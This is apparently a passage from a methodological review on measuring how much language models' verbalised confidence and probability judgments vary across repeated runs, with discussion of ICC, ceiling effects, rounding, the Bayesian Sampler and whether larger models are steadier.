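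In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how many runs are needed to estimate the intraclass correlation (ICC). They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and recorded whether each program passed. Two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08, because most of the error came from which problems fell in each half.

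Zhou and colleagues also warn against counting every run as a separate observation. Five runs on 99 problems give 495 results, but runs of the same problem tend to give similar results. An interval that ignored this was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Their data are passes and failures, so the size of the error may differ for stated confidence, but runs of the same problem still shouldn't be treated as independent.

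Two or three runs may therefore be enough to estimate a model's typical variation over several hundred questions, but a claim about one question needs far more. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of prompt, medical case and model 100 times. That many runs would estimate a single standard deviation to within roughly 16%. With five prompts, 608 cases and three models, the study needed 912,000 responses.

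### The ceiling at 100

A percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, and this limits how much it can vary. Any number c in that range satisfies c² ≤ 100c. If the mean is m, the average of c² can't exceed 100m, and the variance, which is the average of c² minus m², can't exceed 100m − m². The greatest possible standard deviation is therefore

√[ m(100 − m) ].

The largest possible standard deviation is 50 points at a mean of 50, but only about 22 at a mean of 95. A model reaches this limit only if it always states either 0 or 100. With few runs, the limit near the top of the scale is even lower. Five runs that average 95 can't include a 0, since a single 0 would bring the average down to 80 or less. The most variable set possible is 100, 100, 100, 100 and 75, with a standard deviation of 11.2.

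A model can look steadier than another just because it is more confident. Suppose one model averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15, and another averages 95 with a standard deviation of 7. The second standard deviation is less than half the first, but each is about 31% or 32% of the largest possible at its mean. Dividing by this maximum is a useful check, though ordinary variation may not shrink in the same proportion. It is better to compare the models at similar means, for instance on questions where both average between 60 and 70.

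### Rounding and hidden variation

Models' preference for round numbers also affects the measured spread. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a whole-number confidence on questions from three tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). On the standard scale they found these patterns:

| Model | Most frequent value | Share of the three most frequent values | Distinct values used |
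|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1% of responses) | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 |

These percentages count values across questions, not runs. Dai and Wang used a temperature of 0 and did not repeat the questions to measure within-question variation, so the table does not show whether GPT-5.2 would write 95 on the same 42% of questions every time or on a different 42% each time.

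Rounding continues under random sampling. On MMLU, 94.2% of GPT-5.2's confidences were multiples of five at a temperature of 0, and 88.1% were at a temperature of 1. Dai and Wang also examined the token probabilities of two open models at the point where the confidence begins. Multiples of five accounted for 92.4% of the probability they examined for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. Repeated runs of these models should therefore mostly give the same confidence or differ by multiples of five points.

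Rounding makes a test with few runs likely to miss variation altogether. Suppose a model writes 95 with a probability of 0.9 and 90 otherwise. The true standard deviation is 5 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 1.5 points, but the probability that five runs all give the same number is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 0.59. A test needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one 90. These probabilities don't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. If the rarer number were 20 instead of 90, the true standard deviation would be 22.5 points, and 59% of five-run tests would still show no spread.

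The normal-theory table above is useless in these cases, because the measured spread is zero and any multiple of it is also zero. It is more useful to estimate the probability that the next run will give a different number. After five identical runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on that probability is still 45%.

The same example shows why the choice of summary matters. If every question in a large test followed the 95-or-90 pattern, with five runs each, the median standard deviation would be 0, the average about 1.0, and the pooled figure close to the true 1.5.

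### Steady averages and steady questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, report both a model's average confidence over a whole test and its confidence on single questions. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning problems and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the full set six times, using the same prompts but shuffling the order of the problems. Four of the rounds were in December 2024 and the last was in February 2025.

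GPT-3.5's average confidence was 94% in all six rounds. GPT-4o's was 94% in the first and 93% in the other five. Sun and colleagues describe the results as "nearly identical", which is true of the averages. As in the temperature experiment, though, we can learn almost nothing about single problems from averages over so many responses.

The paper's supplement is more informative because it gives the standard deviation of the change in confidence on each problem from one round to another. Dividing this by √2 estimates the within-question standard deviation. For GPT-3.5, the changes had a standard deviation of 3.9 to 4.2 points, which implies 2.8 to 3.0 points within a question. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 2.8 to 3.9 points and 2.0 to 2.8 points. Both models' confidence averaged close to 94%, so the ceiling affected them about equally.

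These values are small, but they don't show how the changes were distributed. The change would have a standard deviation of 4 points if confidence moved by 5 points on 64% of the problems, or by 10 points on 16% of them, and didn't move on the rest. The answers could change too. The main text reports changes of less than 2% per round, which seems to refer to the net change in accuracy, but the supplement's figures imply that about 5% to 7% of GPT-3.5's answers switched between right and wrong from one round to another.

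Sun and colleagues also estimated how well confidence in one round predicted confidence in the next. After adjusting for whether the previous answer was correct and for the order of the problems, they found a coefficient of 0.60 for GPT-3.5 and 0.84 for GPT-4o. These coefficients make GPT-4o look far steadier, but the two models' within-question standard deviations differ by less than a point in the December rounds. The coefficients differ partly because GPT-4o's confidence varied more across problems, with a standard deviation of about 5.8 points compared with 4.5 for GPT-3.5. Even if GPT-4o had varied between rounds as much as GPT-3.5, its ICC would have been about 0.79.

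The spread also depended on when the rounds were run. GPT-4o's within-question standard deviation was 2.0 to 2.2 points among the four December rounds and 2.5 to 2.8 points in comparisons that involved the first or last round. OpenAI may have changed the model between those dates, in which case the comparisons over longer gaps mix random variation with a difference between two versions.

### Reading the spread from token probabilities

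When a service reveals token probabilities, a researcher can calculate the spread of the final number from a single response. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, built a forecasting system on GPT-4o that does this. For each event, the system looks at all the candidate probabilities P_i that the model might write, along with the logarithm w_i of each one's token probability. It then calculates a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation:

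P̂ = Σ_i e^(w_i) P_i / Σ_i e^(w_i)

Û = √[ Σ_i e^(w_i) (P_i − P̂)² / Σ_i e^(w_i) ].

Since e^(w_i) is the probability of the token, these are the mean and standard deviation that very many draws of that token would produce at a temperature of 1. For the earlier invented model that chooses between "90", "80" and "70", the formulas give the mean of 83 and the standard deviation of 7.8 without repeated runs. They also include rare values, because a number with a probability of 10% appears in the token probabilities of every response, while five runs usually miss it.

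Soru and Marshall set the temperature as low as the model allowed and found that probabilities differed by no more than 1% between runs. As with greedy decoding, Û can still be large when the output is this steady.

In their test on 72 events, the complete system had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. The system also had an extra calibration step and access to recent news and trends. Any of these could explain the improvement, so the test doesn't show whether Û is a good guide to a forecast's reliability.

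The method has a more basic limit when a model reasons before it answers, because it leaves out the variation that comes from the reasoning and the answer. To include this variation, a researcher would have to sample several complete responses, calculate P̂ and Û for each, and add the average of Û² to the variance of P̂. This still requires repeated runs, but it removes the noise from drawing the final number.

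### What a study should report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a claim that a model's confidence is steady:

- The exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the model could search the web. Graham and colleagues note that "gpt-5.4" is only a label, and that the company can change the model behind it without notice.
- Whether any software stored and reused earlier responses. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that such caching returns identical output for identical requests, which would look like perfect consistency.
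- Whether the prompt fixed the answer or let it change, with the answer consistency in the second case.
- The number of questions and of runs per question, and the model's mean confidence.
- The pooled within-question standard deviation, together with the share of questions that showed no variation and the largest range on any question.
- The ICC, with the standard deviation between questions that produced it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends collecting enough data to bring the standard error of the ICC down to 0.03, for a 95% interval of about ±0.06.
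- Separate results for identical and reworded prompts. Shyr and colleagues, following the US Food and Drug Administration, call agreement under the same conditions repeatability and agreement under different, pre-specified conditions reproducibility.

Publishing the confidence score from every run also helps, because other researchers can then match models on mean confidence or calculate a measure the original study left out. Zhou and colleagues did this with their passes and failures.

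## What happened when small and large models judged the same probabilities five times?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, repeated identical prompts on smaller and larger models and compared how much the stated probabilities varied. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. In both families, the larger model's probabilities varied less.

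### The experiment

The questions came from 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs described the weather on "a randomly-selected day in England during the year 2025", such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve described things that might be true by 2025 in politics, the economy and technology, such as "Britain left the EU" and "Greece left the EU". For each pair, A and B, the models judged six probabilities: A, B, both, A without B, B without A, and at least one of the two. That makes 144 questions per model.

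Zhu and Griffiths gave the models a standing instruction to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. They ran the models at temperatures of 0 and 1, submitting each prompt five times at temperature 1. Every question named its event and the models wrote no reasoning, so the variation between runs came from sampling the number itself.

One analysis tested coherence, meaning whether the judgments of related events obeyed the rules of probability. For example,

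P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0,

because "A or B" happens when A happens or when B happens without A. A model that gives these three events 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 gets a total of 0.1 instead. Zhu and Griffiths calculated eight such identities. The totals were near zero when an identity had as many positive terms as negative ones, and rose when it had more positive terms. The same pattern appears in people. In both families the larger model came closer to zero, but no model was perfectly coherent.

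The other analysis used a mean-variance curve. For each question, Zhu and Griffiths plotted the variance of the five stated probabilities against their mean, and fitted a curve through the points. All four models' curves were inverted Us, with the most variance near the middle of the probability scale and the least near 0 and 1. The larger models' curves were lower and wider, which they describe as a shift "downward and outward". They published the curves without coefficients or standard deviations, so the size of the difference in percentage points is unknown.

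### The human pattern behind the comparison

Psychologists had already found an inverted U in people. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues analysed four experiments with 59, 84, 69 and 111 participants, largely students at a British university. The questions in three experiments were about the weather on a random day in England, and those in the other were about future events, such as a second term for Joe Biden. Each participant answered every question three times, on a scale from 0 to 100.

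Judgments near the middle of the scale varied most. The fitted curves imply a standard deviation of about 17 to 26 points when a person's answers to a question average 50. These repetitions differ from a model's runs because the participants answered all three rounds in one session and could remember their earlier answers.

The limits of the scale alone do not produce this rounded shape. Sundh and colleagues simulated people who have one fixed probability in mind and add a random error with a constant standard deviation of 10 points. Even when they cut off answers below 0 or above 100, the variance stayed nearly flat across most of the scale and dropped sharply only at the ends.

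The human curve isn't always symmetrical. Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) asked people about dice rolls in five experiments and found that judgments varied most when they were below 0.5 (*Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*).

### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people judge a probability from a small mental sample and then correct for its size. Suppose that someone judges the chance of rain. The account has these steps:

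1. The person has some underlying probability of rain, θ, which need not match the real weather.
2. The person recalls or imagines N days, and x of them are rainy. Over many repetitions x has a mean of Nθ and a variance of Nθ(1 − θ).
3. The raw share x/N is too extreme when N is small, since three rainy days out of three would give 100%. The person therefore combines it with a prior, a general expectation about probabilities. The account uses the distribution Beta(b, b), which has the same effect as adding b rainy days and b dry days to the sample.
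4. The stated probability is (x + b)/(N + 2b). For three rainy days out of three and b = 1, it is 4/5, or 80%.

Over many repetitions, the stated probabilities therefore have

mean = (Nθ + b)/(N + 2b)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2b)².

With b = 1 and θ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.132 for N = 10 and 0.049 for N = 100. With θ = 0.9, these fall to 0.079 and 0.029. Judgments vary less with larger samples, and more for probabilities near 0.5 than for those near 0 or 1.

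Nobody observes θ directly, so Zhu and Griffiths rewrite the variance in terms of the mean judgment, m:

variance = m(1 − m)/N − b(N + b)/[N(N + 2b)²].

This is an inverted U that reaches zero at m = b/(N + 2b) and m = (N + b)/(N + 2b). With b = 1, the curve runs from 0.083 to 0.917 for N = 10, and from 0.010 to 0.990 with a much lower peak for N = 100. Raising N therefore makes the curve lower and wider, like the curves of the larger language models.

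A larger N also makes the judgments more coherent. In the identity above, the prior adds b/(N + 2b) to each judgment, and one of these additions remains after the subtraction. The expected total is 0.083 for N = 10 and 0.010 for N = 100. In this account, a larger N alone can therefore explain both differences between the smaller and larger models.

A weaker prior would not have the same effect. If b falls from 1 to 0.25 while N stays at 10, the ends of the curve move outward to 0.024 and 0.976, but the standard deviation at the peak rises from 0.132 to 0.151.

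Low variance doesn't imply a large sample, either. With N = 0 the judge has only the prior and states 0.5 every time, so the variance is zero. The identity above then totals 0.5, the most incoherence the account allows for it. The outward shift matters because a small model that gave 0.5 for every event would also have zero variance, but its judgments would all sit at one point in the middle of the plot.

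### Probability theory plus noise

A rival account, probability theory plus noise, explains the same human biases without a prior. It also assumes a sample of N instances, but the person misreads each instance with probability d, so that a rainy day sometimes counts as dry and a dry one as rainy. The stated probability is the share of instances that the person reads as rainy. Its mean is

m = (1 − 2d)θ + d.

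If d equals b/(N + 2b), this mean equals the Bayesian Sampler's for every θ, so average judgments of single events can't separate the two accounts. The variances do differ. Misreading happens before the person counts the instances, so the count still behaves like an ordinary random sample and the variance is m(1 − m)/N. The table compares the two accounts' predictions when b = 1 and d takes the matching values.

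| Underlying probability | N | Mean judgment | SD, Bayesian Sampler | SD, probability theory plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.833 | 0.079 | 0.118 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.892 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

The difference is clearest for an event with an underlying probability of zero. Under the Bayesian Sampler, the person never samples an occurrence, and the prior raises the answer to 0.083 every time. Under the rival account, the answer varies because the person misreads a different number of instances each time.

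Sundh and colleagues tested this difference by fitting a straight line to the variance as a function of m(1 − m). Both accounts predict a slope of 1/N, but the Bayesian Sampler predicts a negative intercept, while probability theory plus noise predicts an intercept of zero. The intercept was negative and statistically significant in all four human experiments. Estimates of N ranged from 2.7 to 6.7 and those of b from 0.24 to 0.35. Sundh and colleagues acknowledge that models in which random error acts on the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], can also produce a negative intercept, but only with particular settings.

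### Which account fits language models?

Zhu and Griffiths concede that their models' responses "do not qualitatively differentiate" between the two accounts, but they prefer the Bayesian Sampler for theoretical reasons. Their argument assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this assumption, a language model's prediction of the next token equals an average over possible underlying probabilities, weighted by how plausible each one is given the prompt, which resembles Bayesian inference about the event. They present the link as a conjecture and note that exchangeability may not strictly hold for tokens.

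The derivation also leaves the variation at a temperature of 1 unexplained. It ends with the single most probable number, which would be the same on every run, so it bears only on the typical judgment. If the model instead sampled its answer from the weighted probabilities, and these followed the Beta distribution from the account, the variance would be m(1 − m)/(N + 2b + 1). That formula also gives an inverted U, but with no negative intercept. A language model could therefore show the human shape without drawing anything like N mental samples, and N is best read as a description of how spread out its answers are.

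Sundh and colleagues' regression could help to separate the accounts for language models. Zhu and Griffiths describe the smaller models' curves as pulled further inward, which suggests a negative intercept, but a reader can't check this without the coefficients and their uncertainty. The test would be weakest for the steadiest models. In Sundh and colleagues' simulations with b = 1, the intercept was significant for 87 of 100 simulated participants with N = 3, 16 with N = 10, and none with N = 50. Zhu and Griffiths had more questions and more repetitions, but the accounts differ little at N = 100, as the table shows.

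### Steadier, or only more extreme?

A larger model could look steadier just by giving more extreme probabilities. In the Bayesian Sampler with N = 10 and b = 1, moving θ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the standard deviation by 40%, from 0.132 to 0.079, without increasing the sample size.

Some of the questions make this likely. Britain left the EU in 2020, so a model that had learned this fact would probably answer close to 1 every time, while one that hadn't might answer anywhere on the scale. The larger model's low variance on such a question would come from having learned the answer.

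More extreme estimates move the points along the existing curve towards its ends. If the curve itself shifts down, the larger model varied less on questions with the same mean. In the worked example, raising N from 10 to 100 cuts the standard deviation at a mean of 0.5 by 63%, and more extreme estimates can't explain any of that drop. The reported shift is therefore evidence that the larger models were steadier at matched means, which is the comparison the previous section recommended.

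However, the evidence depends on the fitted curves. A fitted curve peaks near 0.5 even if a model gave few answers there, and its height then depends mostly on questions with answers nearer 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths don't say how many of each model's means fell in the middle range. If the larger models had few, the comparison at 0.5 would be partly extrapolation.

The larger models' curves may be higher than the smaller models' in places. In the worked example, the curves for N = 10 and N = 100 cross at a mean of about 0.91. Above that mean, the judge with the larger sample varies more, because the judge with the smaller sample can hardly give such extreme answers.

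A downward shift doesn't show why a model is steadier. Training might concentrate the token probabilities on one number without improving the model's information about the event, much as lowering the temperature does. According to the caption of the mean-variance plots in the revised version, lower temperature and more parameters both move the curves outward and downward. Zhu and Griffiths stated in the first version that the temperature was 1 for every curve, and the methods in both versions describe repeated runs only at that setting. The comparison between models therefore seems to hold temperature constant, but one model's probabilities can be much more concentrated than another's at the same temperature.

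### What the experiment can support about size

The LLaMA-2 models give the only clean comparison of size, 7 billion parameters against 70 billion. GPT-4 is probably larger than GPT-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI has not published their sizes, and the two may also differ in training. If size had no effect and either model in a pair were equally likely to be steadier, the larger model would be steadier in both pairs a quarter of the time.

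Five runs give only a rough estimate of the variance for a single question, but 144 questions with five runs each provide 576 degrees of freedom, enough to estimate a model's average variance to within about 12% if the questions were independent and equally variable. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the six questions from each pair concern the same two events and variance changes with the mean. A bootstrap that resampled the 24 pairs would show whether the gap between two curves exceeds this uncertainty.

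All the questions were about events in the world, so the result may not apply to a model's confidence in its own answers. This experiment can't show whether a larger model would switch answers less often, or switch just as often while giving each answer a very steady confidence score.

All four models date from 2023 and answered without any written reasoning, so the result applies most clearly to direct answers from older models.

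### Follow-ups since 2024

Several later studies followed up on the finding of incoherence. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Gemma-2-9b, an open model with 9 billion parameters, 1,728 questions about dice rolls and another 1,728 about the opposite outcomes. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.13 on average. The model was more coherent and more accurate when one prompt contained both questions and let it reason before answering.

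*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found a similar contrast. Models' probabilities could contradict one another across separate conversations, but modern reasoning models generally followed the basic rules of probability within a single dialogue. Zhu and Griffiths asked for each judgment separately, so some of the incoherence they found may have arisen because the models had no earlier answer to match. The gap between models and people may also have widened. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites an experiment on the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

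Incoherence and instability don't always occur together, however. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for related probabilities in three wordings, to separate persistent contradictions from intermittent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency, 0.26 on the log-odds scale. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but less of Gemini's. The greater coherence and lower variance that Zhu and Griffiths found in larger models may therefore have separate causes.

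*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later study of repeated judgments, and it used many more runs. It asked eight reasoning models to rate the likelihood of 210 everyday inferences from 0 to 100, such as whether traffic was worse than usual after a highway accident, and repeated every prompt 30 times at the model's default temperature. A model's 30 answers to an inference almost never varied as much as the answers of the 25 to 30 people who judged it. Each person answered only once, so the human spread reflects differences between people and isn't comparable with the variation in one person's repeated judgments that Sundh and colleagues studied.

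The eight models also rarely gave likelihoods in the middle of the scale, where the mean-variance curve peaks. In a follow-up on a sample of the items, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number in all 30 runs. Kamath and colleagues left that model out of their main analysis because it seemed to answer without reasoning and they couldn't tell why. The main comparison included one model from each developer, so their data can't isolate the effect of size.

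## Do newer studies confirm that size brings steadiness?

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports the within-question standard deviation of verbalised confidence by model size. The closest measurements don't isolate the effect of size. Damani and colleagues repeated questions on only one model, which has 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, which differ in age, training and probably size. Zhu and Griffiths' finding that larger models' probabilities varied less therefore still lacks a direct replication. However, researchers have repeated other tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics tests and questionnaires, on models of different sizes.

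### Repeated answers and test scores

The largest of these experiments measured answer consistency but not verbalised confidence. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) gave 23 small open models (2 to 8 billion parameters) and three medium ones (50 to 80 billion) the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. They counted a question as consistent if the model chose the same option in at least nine of the ten runs. The table shows their results for six models on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question.

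| Model | Consistent, temperature 0.3 | Consistent, temperature 1.0 | Consistently wrong, temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% | 22% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 34% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 18% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 87% | 15% |

Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that most small models answer between 50% and 85% of questions consistently, while medium ones exceed 95%. The gap was wider at a temperature of 1.0, where the best of the three small models in the table reached 50% and the worst medium model reached 87%. But consistent answers weren't always correct. On 29% of the questions, Mixtral gave the same wrong answer almost every time.

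The nine-out-of-ten rule is more lenient than it looks, because a model that gives its most common answer with a probability of 0.9 on each run would pass about 74% of the time. The rule also tolerates a single bad run, and Mixtral may have had one. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 percentage points between runs, compared with less than one point for every other model on this test. Unless the published table contains an error, at least one run must have had a very different accuracy from the others. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that larger models may have seen more of the test questions during training, and memorised answers would be steady.

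If larger models do give more consistent answers, their confidence should vary less from switching between answers. Suppose the average confidences for two answers differ by 30 points. Switching alone gives a standard deviation of 15 points if a model splits its runs evenly between the answers, 9 points if it gives one answer in nine runs out of ten, and zero if it never switches. But answer consistency doesn't measure how much the confidence varies while the answer stays the same.

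Test scores show a similar trend over a smaller range of sizes. *EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis and Frey, 2025) ran a test of everyday mathematics ten times on each of three models. The standard deviation of the overall score was 1.71 points for SmolLM2 (135 million parameters), 1.11 for Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and 0.30 for Gemma 3 (4 billion).

Part of this decline is a ceiling effect, because Gemma answered 91% of the questions correctly and SmolLM2 only 24%. If results vary independently between questions, the greatest possible standard deviation of a score is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the accuracy. This limit is about a third lower for Gemma than for SmolLM2, but the measured standard deviation was 82% lower, so the ceiling can't explain most of the difference. Ten runs are too few to show whether the two smaller models differ in steadiness. By the normal-theory intervals given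 earlier, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Llama and from 1.2 to 3.1 for SmolLM2. Each model also comes from a different developer, so differences in training may explain part of the trend.

### Repeated ratings

Ratings are closer to verbalised confidence because the model has to choose a number on a scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had language models fill in questionnaires as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. Each model answered 20 times for each of 30 employee profiles. The 68 items covered attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance, on scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The intraclass correlation (ICC), with employees in place of questions, ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, with a median of 0.87.

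Size doesn't put these models in order. Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, had an ICC of 0.92, about the same as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.93. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, reached only 0.60. Companies don't publish the sizes of most commercial models, but a comparison of lighter and heavier versions from one developer gives a rough idea:

| Developer | Lighter version | Middle version | Heavier version |
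|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 nano: 0.56 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.67 | GPT-5.4: 0.93 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.79 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.93 | Claude Opus 4.8: 0.90 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 0.91 | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.73 |

OpenAI's results support the idea that larger models are steadier, Anthropic's partly support it, and Google's contradict it. Small differences in this table may be due to chance. With 27 profiles and 20 repeats, an ICC of 0.87 on a single scale has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.93. The gap between GPT-5.4 and its nano version is much too large to be due to chance.

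A low ICC doesn't always mean unsteady answers, and here it could mean that a model gives similar answers for different employees. GPT-5.4 mini may be an example. Its ICC was far below that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also calculated the average rank correlation between repeats across the 68 items, and both models scored 0.88. The nano version scored only 0.62, so its answers do seem to have been less steady. The within-employee standard deviation would show which explanation is right, but it can't be calculated from the ICC alone. The sampling settings also differed, because the researchers requested a temperature of 0.7 but the GPT-5 models and Claude Opus 4.7 ran at their developers' default settings.

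Personality questionnaires gave more support to the idea that larger models are steadier. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) ran its tests 100 times on each of four models and found that ChatGLM3-6B and Llama 3.1 8B fluctuated more than the larger ones. On the neuroticism scale, the variance was 14.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 for DeepSeek (standard deviations of 3.8 and 1.8 scale points). The experiment reports the spread directly, so differences between respondents can't distort it as they can an ICC. But a scale score adds up answers to many items, so it may be steady even if individual answers are not.

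*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) did repeat requests for confidence, testing nine models on medical, legal and investment decisions. In the medical version, the model played a clinician who knew one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, each with a stated accuracy of 66.7%. The model then reasoned step by step, chose between two diseases and stated a confidence from 50 to 100. Each task had 52 such cases, and each model completed every task three times. The paper singles out Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o for their high confidence and small error bars, and describes o4-mini as inconsistent in ambiguous cases.

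Those error bars mostly show something other than run-to-run variation. The researchers averaged the three answers to each case before they calculated the standard deviation, which therefore describes differences between cases. If V_b is the variance between cases and V_w is the variance between runs of one case, the variance behind an error bar is about

V_b + V_w/3.

A model with small error bars must have had fairly low run-to-run variation, because V_w can't be more than three times the variance shown. But a model with large error bars may have given each case a steady number that differed from case to case. The error bars are therefore weak evidence of which model was steadiest, and the sizes of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are unknown in any case.

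### Small models that always give the same number

A small model can have a very low within-question standard deviation because it gives nearly the same confidence to everything. Ferdous (2026) tested this in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* with Qwen2-VL-2B, an open model of about 2 billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. For each of 100 photographs, the model had to identify the food from four options and state its confidence. Ferdous then repeated the test with 18 kinds of damage to the photographs, such as blur, glare and poor light.

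Qwen2-VL stated 90% confidence in almost every case, and its average confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. On the darkest photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average confidence fell by only 3 percentage points. Ferdous used greedy decoding and ran each image once per condition, so the experiment doesn't measure run-to-run variation. Still, a model that writes 90% for both clear and unrecognisable photographs would probably write it again for the same photograph. Ferdous notes that the prompt, which included worked examples, may have caused some of this uniformity. The experiment used only one prompt for each model.

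Text-only models behave similarly over a wider range of sizes. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, at temperature 0 and without repeats. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests.

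Larger models were better calibrated in this study, but mainly because they got more answers right. Gemma 3 1B answered 26% of the science questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.69 implies an average confidence of about 94%. The 12-billion-parameter version answered 89% correctly with a calibration error of 0.07, so its average confidence must have been between about 82% and 96%. The two models may therefore have had similar average confidence.

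Shen also measured whether confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored close to 0.5, and the best results among the largest models were only 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.51 on the science questions despite its high accuracy. On average, each model used about 20 different confidence values on a test, so confidence can vary somewhat even when the median is high.

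*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports the same overconfidence on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was roughly 85% to 98%, which was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

Some small models often fail to give a number. Shen could extract a usable confidence from only 72% of Llama 3.2 1B's responses, compared with more than 99% for the other ten models. SmolVLM, the other model in Ferdous's study, gave a readable number in one of five trial attempts. With one prompt wording in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in less than 5% of cases on three of the five tests, but it did so far more often with most other wordings.

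Discarding responses without a readable number can make a model look steadier than it is. If a model states 90% in two runs out of five and gives no readable number in the other three, the standard deviation of the remaining numbers is zero. A fair comparison between small and large models needs both the share of runs that produced a readable number and the spread of those numbers.

Large models can also state near-constant confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models, most of them recent frontier systems, to work out which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. Across all responses, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 5.2 points, while Claude Fable 5's had a mean of 67.7 and a standard deviation of 7.0. The paper concludes that stated confidence was a far better indicator of which model had answered than of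 whether the answer was right.

### Does the number vary between questions?

A low within-question standard deviation is useful only if the confidence also changes from one question to the next. Suppose a small model's confidence has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs of the same question and 1 point between questions, while a larger model's has 4 points between runs and 15 between questions. The small model's confidence varies only a quarter as much between runs, but half of the variance in its confidence is noise, giving an ICC of 0.50. The larger model has an ICC of 0.93, so a single run shows much more reliably how its confidence in one question compares with its confidence in others.

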